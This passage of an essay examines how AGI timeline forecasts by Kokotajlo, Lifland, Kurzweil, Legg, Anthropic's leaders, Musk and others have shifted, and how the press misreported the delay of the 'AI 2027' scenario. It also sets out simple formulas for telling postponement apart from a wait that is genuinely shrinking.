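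The comparison is loose because the 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out. If he expected this point before AGI, his 2020 median for AGI was later than 2030, and the date has since moved earlier. If he expected it after AGI, the date has moved later by more than half a year.

AI Futures Project lists thirteen medians for him from November 2020 to January 2026. A straight line fitted to all of them by least squares has a slope of 0.01, very close to the zero slope of a fixed date, even though his median fell by three years and then rose by more than three.

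### Lifland's medians

| Stated in | Median arrival date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 (for transformative AI) | about 39 |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 28 |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 14.5 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 7.5 |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 6.2 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 8.0 |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 9.6 |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | 9.0 |

Between 2021 and January 2026, Lifland's forecast arrival date moved about 25 years earlier, and the number of years remaining fell by about 30. The choice of measure makes little difference for a revision that large, even allowing for the change of milestone after 2021.

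He has explained most of the steps. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who went into AI were biased towards them. In 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. By December 2024 an early version of his own forecasting model was giving shorter timelines than he had expected. The reversal in July 2025 came partly from correcting that model.

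Lifland and Kokotajlo are colleagues, so their records are not independent. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date because of an argument Lifland made. Lifland says he moved his own forecast to 2035 in mid-2024 partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Their medians were eleven years apart in January 2024 and three years apart by April 2025.

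The economists' test described earlier checks whether revisions tend to go in the same direction as the one before. Kokotajlo's recorded median changed nine times from the rough 2018 figure to a revision in April 2026, and in six of the eight pairs of consecutive revisions, both went the same way. Lifland's record gives the same count. This suggests that both forecasters responded slowly to news, but the numbers are small, one or two of the revisions depend on how AI Futures Project turned a loose remark into a date, and some of the moves to later dates were expected drift.

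### How the press reported a delay

The lengthening made the news twice. When Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that his median was around 2030, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". A median of 2030 doesn't support that claim, since Toby Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's distribution, described earlier, gives a 28% chance of arrival within the term.

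The second wave of coverage followed the group's new forecasting model, and most of it derived from one article in the *Guardian*. In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon") reported that the group now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and put superintelligence in 2034. In Hungary, Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) ("AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed") gave the early 2030s as the earliest that AI could develop itself. But that date was a median estimate, so the forecasters thought AI was about as likely as not to get there sooner.

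In its reply, AI Futures Project listed three errors:

- Some articles implied that the group had been confident of 2027, which it never was.
- They compared the old modal year, the single most likely one, with a new median or with the model's output at its median settings.
- They presented dates from the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when the site was showing results for Lifland's settings.

The second error is easy to make because the scenario's title is a year. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50*, Lifland explained that 2027 had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. His median had moved later by publication in April 2025, but the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Comparing a most likely year with a later median makes the forecast look delayed even if nobody has changed their mind.

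Kokotajlo's median AGI date moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved three and a half. The press was right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo wrote that the group had already expected AGI after 2027 when the scenario came out, and that its timelines had since become slightly longer. But comparing the 2027 in the scenario's title with the 2034 in the articles suggests a shift of seven years. That comparison also mixes two milestones, since 2027 was the date for AI that programs by itself and 2034 was the date for superintelligence.

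### Pace

AI Futures Project also measures how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. *AI 2027* gives figures for many quantities, such as company revenue and how much AI speeds up AI research. The group compares the change in each quantity with the change predicted by that date, and combines the results into an overall pace. At a pace of 100%, events keep up with the scenario, and at 50% they take twice as long.

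A pace turns elapsed time into an expected date. Suppose that the scenario starts at date s and reaches a milestone L years later, and that events move at a fraction p of its speed. Then

expected date = s + L/p

The story begins in mid-2025, and by early 2027, about 20 months later, AI is close to automating all coding. At 65% of the story's pace, the same progress would take about 31 months and end in early 2028. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, also puts automated coding in 2028 if a pace of about 65% continues.

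As long as the measured pace stays the same, this expected date does too, and the wait falls by a year each year. A forecaster could instead assume that events will run at the scenario's full speed from now on. After t years, events have covered pt years of the story, so L − pt years remain and

expected date = s + L + (1 − p)t

This date has a slope of 1 − p. When p is 65%, the date slips by about four months every year and the wait shrinks by about eight. If the pace never changes, both methods reach the same arrival date. The first forecaster makes one large correction at the start, while the second postpones the date a little at a time.

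The pace depends heavily on which measures are included. By August 2026 the group's estimate of the pace was 70% to 90%, the range Todd cites, and the same arithmetic would put automated coding between May and November 2027. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

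The speed-up of AI research was awkward to grade. Commenting on its February grading, AI Futures Project explained that its estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for early 2025. The speed-up had increased during the year, but from a lower starting point than the scenario assumed, so the grade was arguably too harsh.

By some measures of real work, AI progress is falling further behind the scenario. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI released on how its staff use AI. In that data, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicts.

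Another problem is that most of the story's dramatic progress happens in a single year, after AI automates coding and begins to improve itself. A pace measured in 2025 and 2026 comes from the slow part, so it is weak evidence about whether the fast part will happen as written.

### Three updates in 2026

In the second half of 2025 both forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. The group's updates give dates for three milestones. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is defined the same way for the whole research staff, but the comparison is with a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third milestone, AGI in the TED-AI sense, comes after both.

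| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

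Kokotajlo gave December 2030 for AGI and, ten months later, 2027 for an AI researcher. An AI researcher should arrive before AGI, so listing the dates without their milestones would overstate how far his forecast moved.

The April revision moved each date about a year and a half earlier. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task AI can complete, and the group had been extrapolating from those measurements. Newer models had kept to a fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5. After seeing Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would need to manage, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

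That month, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still reported that the group had moved its AGI forecast later, to between 2029 and 2032, after grading progress at two thirds of the expected pace.

The August update moved the dates only slightly, but the November one moved them much more. METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of reaching that level by then had been less than 4%. All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed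 development.

Lifland's median for that milestone moved about three years earlier in under three months. With so little time between the forecasts, both measures show almost the same change.

The authors gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. An author at the top of that range has a median in 2027, as Kokotajlo did from December 2022 to January 2025. If Kokotajlo is that author, his median has returned to where it was four years ago, and the time remaining has fallen from four and a half years to about one.

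凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune") also misreports the update, saying that the forecast moved forward by five months. The forecast moved by a year or more, and the five months are how far the speed-up from AI is ahead of the 2027 scenario.

The evidence behind the update is hard for outsiders to check. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the update but thinks people should have made a large part of it months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. His complaint is consistent with both men's records, in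 which they revised their forecasts in the same direction several times in a row.

### People who keep a date

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil named 2029 for human-level AI in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, and again in books published in 2005 and 2024. The slope is 0, and the wait fell from 30 years to 24 and then to 5. (The 2023 date that Scott Alexander lists for Kurzweil comes from a 2001 projection of when a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of a brain.)

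Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has kept to 2028 almost as long. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as a distribution with a mean of 2028, and in 2023 he gave a 50% chance by 2028. The mean of such a distribution is usually later than its median, so his median may have moved a year or so later even though he named the same year both times. Between the two forecasts, the time remaining until 2028 fell from about 16 years to 5.

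Neither man necessarily ignored the evidence, because encouraging news may have offset the expected drift. The fixed date can't show whether it did.

Anthropic also kept its date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes it as the only AI company with an official AGI timeline. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said "2026 or 2027" at Davos two months earlier, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A year later, Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) still listed the company under early 2027. By then the time remaining had fallen from about two years to less than one.

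Of the three dates, Anthropic's falls due first, then Legg's and Kurzweil's.

### People who keep a distance

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, usually gives his forecasts as a number of years remaining. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* reports that he said in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 10 years away and gave the same range in March 2025. As dates, that is 2028 to 2033 followed by 2030 to 2035, a slope of 1. But this slope is based on only two statements, and the range is wide enough that he could have repeated it without noticing that the dates had moved by two years.

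Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away, or around 2035. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that by December Karpathy was describing AI coding agents as an earthquake for his profession. His mood had plainly changed, but he gave no new date with the remark, so the change in his forecast can't be measured in years.

Elon Musk is the usual example of a forecaster whose predicted date stays a constant distance away. Critics point out that he promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025, and Intelligibberish accuses him of moving his AGI date twelve months later each January, which would be a slope of 1.

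Musk's dated statements only partly fit the charge. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) reports that when asked in May 2024 how long AGI would take, he answered, "Next year." Gizmodo reports that in late 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. By March 2026 his date was the end of 2026. If each date is taken as the end of the year named, a line through the three points has a slope of about 0.6, and the wait fell from 1.6 years to 0.8. Inhumain reports that he was already predicting 2026 by November 2024, and using that prediction for the middle point lowers the slope to about 0.4.

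Three second-hand statements are weak evidence, and the month of each one matters. Someone who always says "by the end of next year" is naming a wait of 24 months in January and 12 months in December. Over many years the forecast date moves back one year per year (a slope of 1), but within any calendar year it stays fixed (a slope of 0). Musk has also given a 10% chance that Grok 5 would reach AGI, which doesn't tell us his median date.

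It is even harder to tell whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved his date. In September 2024 he wrote of "a few thousand days", which could mean anything from 2,000 days (five and a half years) to 9,000 (almost 25 years). Inhumain converts the phrase to a date of about 2032. Early in 2025 Altman said that AGI would probably come before Trump's presidency ends in January 2029, but nobody can say whether that was an earlier date without knowing what he meant by "a few".

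### Do company leaders keep AI a constant distance away?

Company leaders have a reason to keep predicting that AGI is near, since they raise money on the prospect of it. Marcus called the 2027 scenario practically marketing material for companies such as OpenAI. A forecast of two or three years would suit a leader who is raising money, because it is near enough to justify the investment but can't be proven wrong this year.

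Critics say that Amodei in particular has moved his date back. In 2023 he said that within two or three years, AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Some twenty months later, he again seemed to place human-level AI two or three years away. His defenders reply that he was forecasting two different things, because holding a conversation is much easier than doing research like a Nobel Prize winner.

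The dates also favor Amodei more than his critics acknowledge. His August 2023 forecast of two to three years pointed to around the start of 2026, and his March 2025 forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027" put the date about a year later. Even if both forecasts were for the same milestone, the slope would be a little over a half, and the wait would have fallen from two and a half years to less than two.

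The best evidence on company leaders' accuracy is the scoring that Todd published in October 2026. Unlike most of the other forecasters scored, the leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little". Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

This is a different failing from keeping a constant distance. Suppose the milestone will arrive at date T, and that a leader always understates the wait by a factor k. At time t the leader says that (T − t)/k years remain, so the stated date is

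D = t + (T − t)/k

and its slope is 1 − 1/k. Todd's range, where k lies between 1 and 3, gives slopes from 0 to 0.67. A leader with k = 2, talking about something that will arrive in 2030, names 2027 in 2024, 2028 in 2026 and 2029 in 2028. To a critic this looks like endless postponement, yet the stated wait shrinks from three years to two to one, and reaches zero when the milestone arrives. For a slope of 1, k would have to be infinite.

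One of Amodei's forecasts shows the pattern, if his company's account is accurate. *2025 in AI predictions* records that in March 2025 he predicted AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The forecast failed for the industry as a whole, and Intelligibberish complains that the claim was later narrowed to Anthropic. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. That was ten months after the prediction, or 1.7 to 3.3 times the predicted wait. However, Cherny was describing his own employer, and such a forecast is most likely to come true at an AI company.

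Todd's scoring also comes from a period of unusually fast progress, which makes anyone who forecasts early arrival look more accurate. It covers only outcomes that people can already check, so a leader could be right about those to within a factor of three and still say every year that AGI is two years away.
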